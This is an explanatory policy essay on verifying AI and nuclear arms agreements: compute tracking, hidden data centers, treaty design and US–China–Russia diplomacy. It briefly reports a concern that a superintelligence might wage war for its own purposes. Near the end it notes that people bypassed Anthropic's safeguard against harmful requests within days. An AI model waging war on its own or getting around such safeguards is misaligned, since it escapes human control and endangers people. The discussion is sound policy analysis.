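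Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton published a trial of the second approach in Nature Communications in 2016. They fired neutrons through an object into detectors filled with droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. In a real inspection, the host would secretly preload the detectors with bubbles in the reverse of the pattern a real warhead would produce. A real warhead would then bring every detector to the same total, so the inspector would learn nothing about its shape. A dummy would leave some totals too high or too low. The inspector would decide at random which detectors to use on which object, so a host who preloaded them dishonestly would risk being caught.

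The researchers used arrangements of small steel and aluminum cubes instead of warheads. The method confirmed when two arrangements matched and revealed when they differed. The test shows that the physics works, but not that two militaries would accept the equipment around real weapons. The method also can't find a warhead that the host never declared.

### What nuclear experience suggests about AI

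*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections and finds no known major failure by the strongest systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Under earlier and weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb.

This record is encouraging, though it leaves out any violations that went undetected. Detection also didn't save the INF Treaty, which collapsed after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

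Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements if engineers and governments prepare for it. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited system that they could later expand, which is how all the strongest nuclear systems developed.

A more recent paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task more finely. Inspectors would confirm that declared AI work is what its owner claims, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. Even if inspectors monitored its declared data centers perfectly, for example, it could still hide another one.

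### Following the chips and finding the data centers

The easiest place to start tracking AI chips is the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left a few plants and follow them to declared data centers. Companies already keep records, but an international register of chips is still a proposal.

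Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which was never meant to be complete, covers only 15% of the chips.

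Satellites can help find the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A site with the power of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test on sites whose owners weren't trying to hide them, and intelligence agencies may do better. A government could also hide a site underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

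Electricity records are of limited use for finding AI data centers. A load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power day and night. A load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation to see its records, while they can collect satellite images without anyone's permission.

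### How many chips would a secret training run need?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's specification for the H100 gives a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose a real training run achieves 40% of that, or 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Six months contain about 1.577 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip would perform

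3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 1.577 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ operations.

The number of chips needed to reach the limit in six months is therefore

10²⁴ ÷ (6.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 160.

With Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast in the same arithmetic, it would take about 70. Other proposals set higher limits, which would need larger sites:

| Training limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in six months | Approximate power | What a satellite might see |
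|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 megawatts | Two shipping containers |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 megawatts | A building with ordinary coolers |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 megawatts | A very large data center |

Satellites alone therefore can't enforce the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. They become reliable only when a site has 10,000 H100s. A site that size could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, some 60 times the limit, and would pass the limit in about three days. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching that run in progress, so they would have to find the chips beforehand.

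A low limit still leaves time between a violation and danger. Some existing models took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so crossing the limit wouldn't by itself give the cheater a decisive advantage. If the danger began at 10²⁷, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach it, and one with 100,000 would need nearly ten months. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and better algorithms keep lowering that threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years from now about 18 chips could do what takes 160 today.

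This is why Scher and colleagues want to monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, not just the big data centers. But ten clusters of 16 also make 160 chips, so a cheater who could link them efficiently might reach the limit in six months without using a monitored site. And even if inspectors found 98.5% of the 20.2 million existing chips, as the estimate reported by Alexander suggests, they would miss about 300,000. A single project with all of those chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three months.

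The more optimistic research mostly concerns larger projects. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, which is 30 times the draft's limit.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the owner is using them. Guards and cameras at the doors can show whether anyone moves chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this highly feasible within two years, because data centers already have fences and cameras, and START provided for similar monitoring at missile plants. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering.

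Other devices could monitor the computing work being done. A sensor on a power cable might distinguish training a new model from everyday use of an existing one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip in a specially equipped server, including cases in which training was hidden within work declared as everyday use. These conditions differ greatly from those in a data center whose owner controls the building and wants to deceive the sensor.

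Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips, or rerun part of a declared training run on a computer both sides trust and compare the results. These methods could work with existing chips, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems for each. Both sides would also need to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would worry that an American sensor was being used to steal their models, while American officials would worry that a Chinese-built one was giving false readings.

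The most precise record could come from the chip itself. Some chips already have security features that check their software when they start, and engineers might extend these features to keep a private log of the chip's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware methods by feasibility. Three of the methods that treaties most need are listed as being in the research stage: meters that count a chip's operations, proof that a training run matches its description, and built-in off-switches.

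| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Company records exist; an international register is a proposal | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | Power companies have them | Many other users look similar |
| International inspections of AI data centers | A proposal, with nuclear precedents | Countries must admit foreigners |
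| Sensors on cables and networks | Prototypes and research | Deception, and distrust of the equipment |
| Chips that report their own use | Basic security features exist; treaty-grade reporting is in research | Older chips, and distrust of the manufacturer |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | In use for other purposes | Nobody can say in advance how well they would work |

None of these devices can monitor a chip that inspectors haven't found. The problem is worse for limits on research, because research may need far less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning people's requests to AI systems for signs of forbidden work. It concludes that inspectors could have high confidence in this method only if they monitored virtually all the relevant chips, because a few chips are enough to run an existing model.

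### People who might talk

A secret project also needs staff, and any of them might report it. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. With 200 employees, the chance that at least one reports the project that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 employees, it is about 18%.

The true chance could be far lower than 1% in a country that imprisons leakers, especially since the government would choose loyal staff. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to contact inspectors and probably protection abroad. Inspectors could also interview engineers and look for inconsistencies, while intelligence agencies intercept messages and recruit spies. Baker and colleagues think governments could use these methods soonest, since they require little new technology. They also have a different weakness from the satellites, so an employee with a guilty conscience might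 still expose a project that had disguised its cooling equipment.

Intelligence is hard to use as evidence, however. If the United States learned of a Chinese data center from a spy, it might be unable to prove the accusation without exposing the spy. A right to short-notice inspections would help, because the United States could ask for a visit without explaining its suspicions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, though, China could veto the visit.

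### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

A ban on AI in nuclear command would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet examine a model and agree on what it will do.

Counting chips wouldn't help either, because a trained model that sorts radar signals might run on a single server. A government could show inspectors a system without AI and add it in a software update after they left, and it would be very reluctant to let them read the code. Even if the government hid nothing at the command post, inspectors there would miss AI used elsewhere, such as in an intelligence office that writes reports for the president.

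The available proposals therefore mostly involve checking procedures. Kimball calls for regular reports and independent audits, but a rival would have to trust the auditors. The forecasting survey includes "failsafe reviews", which would give other countries little proof because each government would review itself.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a stronger check for conventional weapons that might select targets by themselves. After each attack, the military would keep a sealed record of who made the decision and what information they had, and give an outside body a short code calculated from that record. If another country later questioned the attack, the military could open the record, and the outside body could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed the record. This would prevent a government from inventing a human decision afterward, but not from writing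 a false record at the time.

Nuclear forces carry out no such attacks that could be recorded, so governments would have to apply the method to exercises. They could also invite observers to an exercise. Observers can much more easily confirm that two officers must turn keys before a missile launches than that a network contains no AI. But they still wouldn't know whether the officers had any reason to doubt the software's instruction to turn the keys.

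## Would the political disputes have to be settled too?

Inspectors can show that a rival is keeping an agreement, but they can't stop the rival from abandoning it during a crisis over Taiwan or Ukraine. Some planners think hostile states can still keep limits on weapons and AI, because each state wants to survive. Others think the limits won't last unless the states at least contain the disputes that could lead them to fight.

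### Can enemies keep limits on weapons and AI?

The Cold War is the best evidence that rivals can cooperate on nuclear risks without settling their political disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and both countries largely observed the unratified SALT II limits until 1986. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* similarly argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation can support cooperation on AI despite the rivalry.

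Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution would start with the disputes. His 2025 paper, *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, proposes that governments resolve or ease the main territorial conflicts, control dangerous technologies, tackle threats such as pandemics, and reduce poverty. He argues that the territorial conflicts prevent real cooperation on AI safety because they give the great powers reason to use AI in their military planning against each other.

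Recent events partly support him, since Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine and China broke off arms control consultations in a dispute over Taiwan. But Russia and the United States both said they would keep to New START's limits. In that case, as with SALT II, the political conflict damaged the formal process more than the limits.

An AI agreement might not survive that kind of damage, because satellites can't replace inspectors at a data center as well as they can at a missile silo. A change in who controls Taiwan could also upset the balance in AI because of the island's chip factories. The case for leaving the disputes aside is therefore stronger for nuclear weapons than for AI.

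### Settling the disputes or containing them

For Ukraine, O'Hanlon suggests a new security arrangement that provides for its defense but keeps it out of NATO, even in the long term. For Taiwan, he suggests that Taipei and Beijing explore a federation, confederation or commonwealth that would permanently preserve Taiwan's autonomy. In each case, the outside government or organization with the most credibility would lead mediation. He describes no penalty for breaking a settlement. He says the ideas need more work and that none will succeed quickly or easily.

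Both ideas face the commitment problem. China promised in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after Britain handed it over in 1997, but Beijing imposed a sweeping national security law there in 2020. Taiwan would want a stronger guarantee. It could keep its own armed forces, but then Beijing would gain little beyond a change of name.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. None of them promised to fight for it, and Russia broke its promise twenty years later by seizing Crimea. A more convincing arrangement would need either a very strong Ukrainian army or foreign governments willing to go to war for Ukraine. Russia might regard such a foreign commitment as equivalent to NATO membership.

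The RAND report *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) proposes containing the disputes instead of resolving them. Each government would accept the other's political legitimacy, give up any aim of total victory, and renounce technologies and doctrines that put the other's nuclear deterrent at risk. On AI, the report suggests that the two governments warn each other that interference with data centers or chip factories would bring an immediate and proportional response.

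On Taiwan, the United States could declare that it doesn't support independence, seek a permanent separation or oppose peaceful unification. China could reaffirm that it prefers peaceful unification and would use force only in the extreme circumstances set out in its law. Regular talks between senior officials would reduce surprises. No court or inspector would enforce these commitments. Mazarr and colleagues rely on deterrence, including the threat that a blockade would make China an international pariah.

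Even agreeing on what to preserve would be difficult. As Mazarr and colleagues point out, the United States mostly wants to lock in present arrangements, while China wants to change them. China might still accept delay if its leaders expect to be in a better position later. If they came to think that Taiwan was drifting away for good, they would have more reason to act sooner. American reassurances are meant to keep Beijing patient by suggesting that time is on China's side, but that same suggestion could alarm Taipei.

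Critics see such reassurance as weakness. Mazarr and colleagues cite the former congressman Mike Gallagher, who argues that persistent dialogue with Beijing risks inviting war. Their own strategy combines firmness with reassurance, setting clear lines against coercion while taking steps to make escalation less likely. Their Taiwan proposals look ahead only about five to seven years. A seven-year arrangement would need four renewals to last 35 years. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be 41% (0.8⁴).

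RAND promoted the report in an October 2025 newsletter, *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry*, but withdrew it within a couple of days of publication, according to The Wire. In July 2026 RAND's page for the report still listed it as "withdrawn for further review" and gave no reason. RAND's general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, cites both quality standards and unspecified other reasons, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the findings were wrong. The proposals are best read as the views of three researchers, not as RAND's position.

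### A concert of powers

Other plans would change how the great powers deal with each other in general. *The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) proposes a permanent steering group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The group would be modeled on the Concert of Europe, through which five powers managed their disputes after Napoleon's defeat in 1815.

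Senior diplomats from the six members would meet regularly at a headquarters in a neutral place such as Geneva or Singapore, and leaders would gather at short notice in a crisis. They would discuss Taiwan, nuclear programs and rules for AI, and leave other bodies to carry out any decisions. Members would accept existing borders and each other's systems of government. They would have no vetoes, formal votes or binding obligations. If one member acted alone, the others would coordinate a response. They would expel a persistent aggressor and unite against it.

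Haass and Kupchan assumed no member would be bent on conquest. They acknowledged Russia's seizures of land in Georgia and Ukraine, but didn't yet consider Russia committed to wholesale expansion. Eleven months later, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under their rules, the other members might then have had to expel the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal, which would have left the group unable to manage the most pressing danger.

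Nicu Popescu of the European Council on Foreign Relations had already made two other objections, in an exchange that Al Majalla reprinted. The first was that the Concert of Europe prevented war among its members for only 38 years, until the Crimean War in 1853, while the Cold War lasted 43 years without a direct Soviet–American war. The second was that the concert's diplomacy worked because members could threaten to attack one another, and nuclear weapons make that threat much less believable.

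Haass and Kupchan replied that they would gladly accept a concert that kept the peace until 2060. That is a fair answer to the complaint that 38 years is too short, but it doesn't show that a concert would do better than the present system. By Popescu's count, the present system will match the old concert's record in 2027 if the great powers avoid war until then. Haass has written, in Al Majalla's *How a World Order Ends*, that the goodwill behind the concert was gone by the time of the Crimean War. If goodwill made the concert possible, setting up a new one may not produce that goodwill.

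Kupchan has since revised the idea. In *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, an interview with Georgetown University, he says he expects each region to develop its own rules, with several informal concerts overseeing global problems. This would suit powers that disagree about values, but it leaves open who would set the rules for Ukraine, which lies between the European Union and Russia.

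### A treaty against war itself

The Universal Global Peace Treaty is more ambitious. John Draper first connected it to the danger of militarized superintelligence in 2020, and Carayannis and Draper developed the argument in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022). They fear that a state might use superintelligence to dominate the world, that a rival might attack first to prevent this, or that the AI might wage war for its own purposes.

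States joining the treaty would promise not to declare or wage war on each other, to reduce deaths from armed conflict over time, and to teach about the treaty in schools. An optional protocol would send civil wars to peace commissions for arbitration. A separate convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons based on human-level AI or superintelligence. The main treaty would take effect after 40 countries ratified it.

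Complaints under the treaty would go to the United Nations, and Carayannis and Draper say Article 2 of the UN Charter would make the treaty enforceable. But Article 2 already forbids aggression, and Washington, Moscow and Beijing could each veto any Security Council action against themselves. Forty smaller countries could bring the treaty into force without any nuclear power joining. The proposed weapons convention is modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a verification system.

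Carayannis and Draper expect social pressure to help, citing Giovanni Mantilla's archival research, which found that Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly out of self-interest and partly to be seen as civilized. The conventions are a weak comparison, because they limit how states fight but don't require them to give up war. Carayannis and Draper also hope that a superintelligence might respect the treaty, but nobody has evidence on how such a system would treat it. The treaty might strengthen the norm against war, but it wouldn't decide the status of Taiwan or give Russia and Ukraine a border they both accept.

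### Joining the issues

Negotiators can try to make a hard question easier by combining it with others, which is called issue linkage. Suppose the United States could limit its missile defenses, and China could cap its warheads and admit inspectors. The numbers below are invented values for each side:

| Deal | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on missile defense | −2 | +5 |
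| Chinese warhead cap with inspections | +5 | −2 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

Each deal alone makes one side worse off, so that side refuses it, but the combined deal benefits both. The sides could add exchanges over trade or territory, as long as neither has to deliver its part long before the other.

The weakness of linking the talks is that one failure can block every agreement. Suppose nuclear, AI, trade and territorial talks each have a 70% chance of success, independently of the others. If negotiators keep them separate, they would reach 2.8 agreements on average and have a more than 99% chance of at least one. If all four must succeed together, the chance of any agreement is only 24% (0.7⁴). Linkage would have to raise each chance to about 91% for the package to produce as many agreements on average. Linkage might help that much with two issues that fit together well, like those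 in the table, but that is a lot to expect for a package that includes Taiwan.

Détente, the easing of Soviet–American tension in the 1970s, included both kinds of result. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger linked arms control and trade to Soviet behavior elsewhere. Linkage worked in Europe, where West Germany would not ratify a treaty with Moscow accepting postwar borders until there was a satisfactory agreement on access to West Berlin. The four powers responsible for Berlin reached one in September 1971, and West Germany ratified the treaty the following year.

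In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to lower barriers to Soviet exports, but Congress made this conditional on freer emigration, especially for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the condition and canceled the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though it had begun falling before the cancellation. Moscow had allowed more people to leave while the bargaining was private, but resisted once Congress demanded it publicly.

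Some of détente's successes came when leaders ignored linkage. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before Nixon was due in Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev received him anyway, and they signed the ABM Treaty and the Basic Principles. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. This record favors trading concessions across two or three closely related issues and keeping earlier agreements in place if a later negotiation fails.

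### How rivalries end

Ending the rivalry itself would be a more lasting solution. Heath and Thompson (2018), in *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile*, argue that war is still avoidable, but that proposals for cooperation are unlikely to end the US–China rivalry because they don't address its structural causes. In a later interview with Kuo (2022), in *Stabilizing Great Power Rivalries*, Heath said he expected the rivalry to last many years.

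In a 1995 study of rivalries since 1816, Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl found that most long rivalries ended soon after a large political shock, such as a world war or a change in the balance of power. Such shocks are common enough that some rivalries would have ended soon after one by chance. Planners can also do little with the finding except be ready for an opportunity.

Kupchan's 2010 book *How Enemies Become Friends* offers more practical guidance. In his account, one state gives up something it values to test the other's intentions, and the other responds in kind. The two societies then have more contact, and eventually people stop thinking of the other country as an enemy. Kupchan finds that trade usually follows political reconciliation rather than causing it, and that democracies can make peace with other kinds of government. Similar cultures and social orders make success more likely,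 which is discouraging for the United States and China.

The table combines three of Kupchan's cases with two reconciliations between nuclear powers.

| Former rivals | Nuclear weapons at the time | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| The five powers of the Concert of Europe, from 1815 | None | Exhaustion after long wars, and agreed borders |
| Britain and the United States, from 1895 | None | British concessions, as Britain faced other rivals |
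| Brazil and Argentina, from 1979 | None, though both had nuclear programs | Settlement of a dispute over river dams, then mutual inspections |
| The United States and China, 1971–1979 | Both | A shared Soviet enemy, with Taiwan's status left open |
| China and the Soviet Union, from the mid-1980s | Both | Soviet troop cuts and concessions on the border |

None of these cases closely resembles three nuclear powers trying to make peace at once. The Concert of Europe included more than two powers but predated nuclear weapons, and the nuclear cases involved only two countries. In the 1970s, the United States and China came together partly because both feared the Soviet Union. Today, opposition to the United States helps hold Russia and China together. This kind of reconciliation can't include all three, because it depends on rivalry with the one left out. Fear of uncontrolled AI could in principle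 replace a shared enemy, but the three governments would have to agree on how serious the danger is.

The American opening to China shows that nuclear powers can contain a territorial dispute for a long time without settling it. In 1972 the United States acknowledged the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China, but didn't endorse Beijing's claim to rule it. The two countries haven't fought over the island since. The opening also hurt Taiwan, because the United States cut formal relations with it in 1979 and ended their defense treaty a year later.

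### The interests of smaller states

Great powers may make peace by giving away things that belong to others. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, whose government had no seat at the talks, and war came within a year. Even a successful reconciliation can have this fault. When Britain and the United States became friends in the 1890s, they sent Venezuela's border dispute with British Guiana to a tribunal with no Venezuelan judge. In 1899 it awarded Britain about 90% of the disputed land. Venezuela rejected the decision in 1962 and still claims the territory, which is now part of Guyana.

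A bargain over Ukraine or Taiwan would be unjust if it gave away their people's right to govern themselves, and it could also make war more likely. A state that gains land by threatening its neighbors has reason to do so again. Other vulnerable countries might decide they need nuclear weapons, especially after seeing what happened to Ukraine. The victims might also refuse to comply. The United States could withhold weapons from Ukraine but couldn't make Ukrainians stop fighting.

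Haass and Kupchan are aware of the problem. They reject spheres of influence, because letting great powers do as they like in nearby countries encourages expansion and provokes resistance. In their concert, four regional organizations would have permanent delegations, and leaders of countries involved in a dispute would attend summits about it. However, neither Ukraine nor Taiwan belongs to any of the four organizations, and China would probably object to treating Taiwan as a country. When Popescu complained that the old concert favored strong states over weak ones, Haass and Kupchan replied, "But that's the point," arguing that small groups work better.

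Mazarr and colleagues acknowledge that a stable arrangement between major rivals always involves other countries. They write that a lasting settlement in Europe after the Cold War would have required the West to limit its security ties with Russia's neighbors, even though it believed those countries had the right to choose for themselves. Yet one of their bolder ideas is for Washington to use its influence over Taiwan to discourage actions that upset Beijing. If that meant asking Taiwan not to declare independence, it would help preserve the self-government Taiwan already has, but pressing Taiwan to accept unification would not.

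The best reply to the objection is that smaller states also need the great powers to avoid war. A war over Taiwan would be fought in Taiwan, and a nuclear exchange over Ukraine could destroy Ukraine. But this justifies only restraints that make such a war less likely. The great powers can limit their own missiles, exercises and AI systems without deciding who governs anyone else. They have a much weaker claim to trade away another country's land or alliances, and any settlement of those should require that country's consent.

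The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how states can contain a dispute without approving what caused it. Thirty-five countries agreed not to change Europe's borders by force, but allowed peaceful changes by agreement. The United States signed without recognizing the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. A similar promise could reduce the danger over Ukraine without recognizing Russia's conquests, or over Taiwan without settling its final status. People under foreign rule might still wait a long time for it to end. The three Baltic states regained their independence in 1991, sixteen years after Helsinki, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

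## What would keep an agreement in force for decades?

The Helsinki Final Act has no end date or withdrawal clause, but it isn't legally binding. A binding agreement to limit weapons or AI would need rules on how long it lasts and how governments can amend or leave it. It would also need institutions that keep working when relations are bad, and support from leaders who had no part in negotiating it.

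### Fixed terms and open-ended treaties

New START had a ten-year term, and its text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allowed an extension of up to five years. Washington and Moscow used that extension in 2021. When it ran out in February 2026, they had no legal way to prolong the treaty, as the American delegation told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the next day. The delegation added that the old limits no longer suited the United States, so a better clause might not have saved them. But under an open-ended treaty, a government could not have escaped the limits just by waiting for them to expire, as it could under New START; it would have had to announce that it was leaving and explain why.

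Governments often choose fixed terms. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, reports that the typical agreement in the book's random sample of treaties has an end date, as do over 80% of the economic agreements. A fixed term gives a government that fears a bad bargain a chance to renegotiate without breaking its word.

The cost is that an approaching end date weakens the reason to comply. In the repeated game described earlier, a government whose rival notices cheating after one period complies only if its discount factor, *d*, is at least 0.5. If the agreement has only a chance *s* of surviving from one period to the next, whatever anyone does, the condition becomes

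d × s ≥ 0.5.

A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would then comply only if it thought the agreement had at least a 71% chance of surviving each period. In the last period before a fixed end date, that chance is zero and a government does better by cheating. Each side can foresee this, so it has less reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the start.

Governments don't always break an agreement just because it is about to end. Washington and Moscow largely kept to New START's limits until it expired, probably because a few extra warheads in the last months would have gained them little. A head start in AI might be worth much more.

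The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had no end date since 1995, but its members still hold a conference every five years to review it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, yet the treaty stayed in force. If it had needed a new vote each time, either failure might have ended it. However, countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

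| Treaty | Intended duration | Notice needed to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months, with reasons | North Korea, though many members reject its withdrawal |
| ABM Treaty | Indefinite | Six months, with reasons | The United States |
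| New START | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months, with reasons | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Indefinite | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Indefinite | One year, or longer if the country is at war | Nobody |

### The right to leave

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60% contained an exit clause, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Most of the treaties were bilateral, so the figures may understate how common exit clauses are in multilateral ones.

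An exit clause can make a government more willing to accept strict limits, because it can leave if they turn out badly. But if leaving is too easy, the other members will hesitate to depend on the agreement, and some may threaten to leave in order to extract concessions. Withdrawals are uncommon, however. Helfer counted 1,546 between 1945 and 2004 among 5,416 multilateral agreements, and they involved only 3.5% of the agreements.

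Arms control treaties usually require a state that withdraws to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The state judges for itself whether such events have occurred, so the clause mostly ensures a public explanation and a delay before withdrawal.

The notice period before a withdrawal can matter more than the explanation for it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) discusses earlier theories that long notice periods make members less tempted to profit from others' restraint, because the others have time to respond. Koremenos and Nau's data fit these theories, since treaties on subjects where members are tempted to cheat tend to have longer notice periods.

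Notice periods can have loopholes. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it decided to leave again in 2003, it claimed it had to wait only the one remaining day. A new agreement should state that a country that halts its withdrawal must start the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

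Leaving a treaty can also hurt a government's later diplomacy, since the political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that the other members go on to ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. That may not deter a leader who doesn't want more agreements, and it won't keep the treaty in force after a major power leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that many international organizations can survive the loss of an average member, but the United States, Russia and China wouldn't be average members of an agreement designed around the three of them.

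A state that wants temporary relief from an agreement may not need to leave it. Trade treaties have long contained escape clauses, which let a member suspend some of its obligations in an emergency. Governments used the main one 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the trading system survived. New START let each side exempt its bases from inspection in exceptional cases, and Russia did so in August 2022, citing the pandemic, flight bans and visa problems. The treaty had no clause for suspending it as a whole, so when Putin did so in February 2023, the United States called the suspension legally invalid. A narrow escape clause with a time limit would give a government in political trouble a less drastic option than withdrawal. The clause would need to exclude limits on the most dangerous activities, such as large AI training runs, where a short suspension could be enough for a breakout.

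### When should limits on AI end?

An AI agreement has to deal with its planned end as well as early withdrawal, because most proposals expect governments to lift the limits once AI is safe enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified criteria for ending once its aim had been met. Their exit rules mainly deal with states that want to leave before then.

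Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute, and asks what condition should be met before they raise the cap. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to confirm, and leave governments enough control that they would be willing to sign.

| Condition for raising the cap | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute when it arrives | The date has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer |
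| A period without serious AI incidents | Officials can count incidents | Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause one, and safe use of weaker AI proves little about stronger AI |
| Approval by a council of experts | The experts could judge the danger directly | Governments may disagree with them about which risks matter |
| A technical safety test | Developers would have a clear goal | A system could pass and still be dangerous |
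| Creation of a joint global AI project | It would remove much of the pressure to race | If the project needs a particular country, that country could hold out for concessions |

Finke's example of a technical test shows how hard it is to choose one. Anthropic built a defense against harmful requests. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past it, but none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a version to the public, several people managed it within five days.

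Because nobody yet knows the right condition for relaxing the cap, Finke recommends deciding later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions. These would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then need to agree to the proposals. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The plan is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding cuts to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose restrictions from the start and postpone only the terms for lifting them.

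The weak point is the fifth year. If the cap lapses by default, a government that wants to race can reject every proposal without claiming any extraordinary event. Reversing the default would let a country that benefits from the cap keep it forever by refusing to approve any condition. A possible compromise is to continue the cap for a few more years unless at least two of the largest members vote to end it. Developers might also spend the fifth year stockpiling chips, as Finke acknowledges, so the agreement would have to limit preparations as well as training.

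Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of such a data center so far took around four months. Members should be able to leave before the outsider is ready, so the notice period shouldn't be longer than that. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analyzed.

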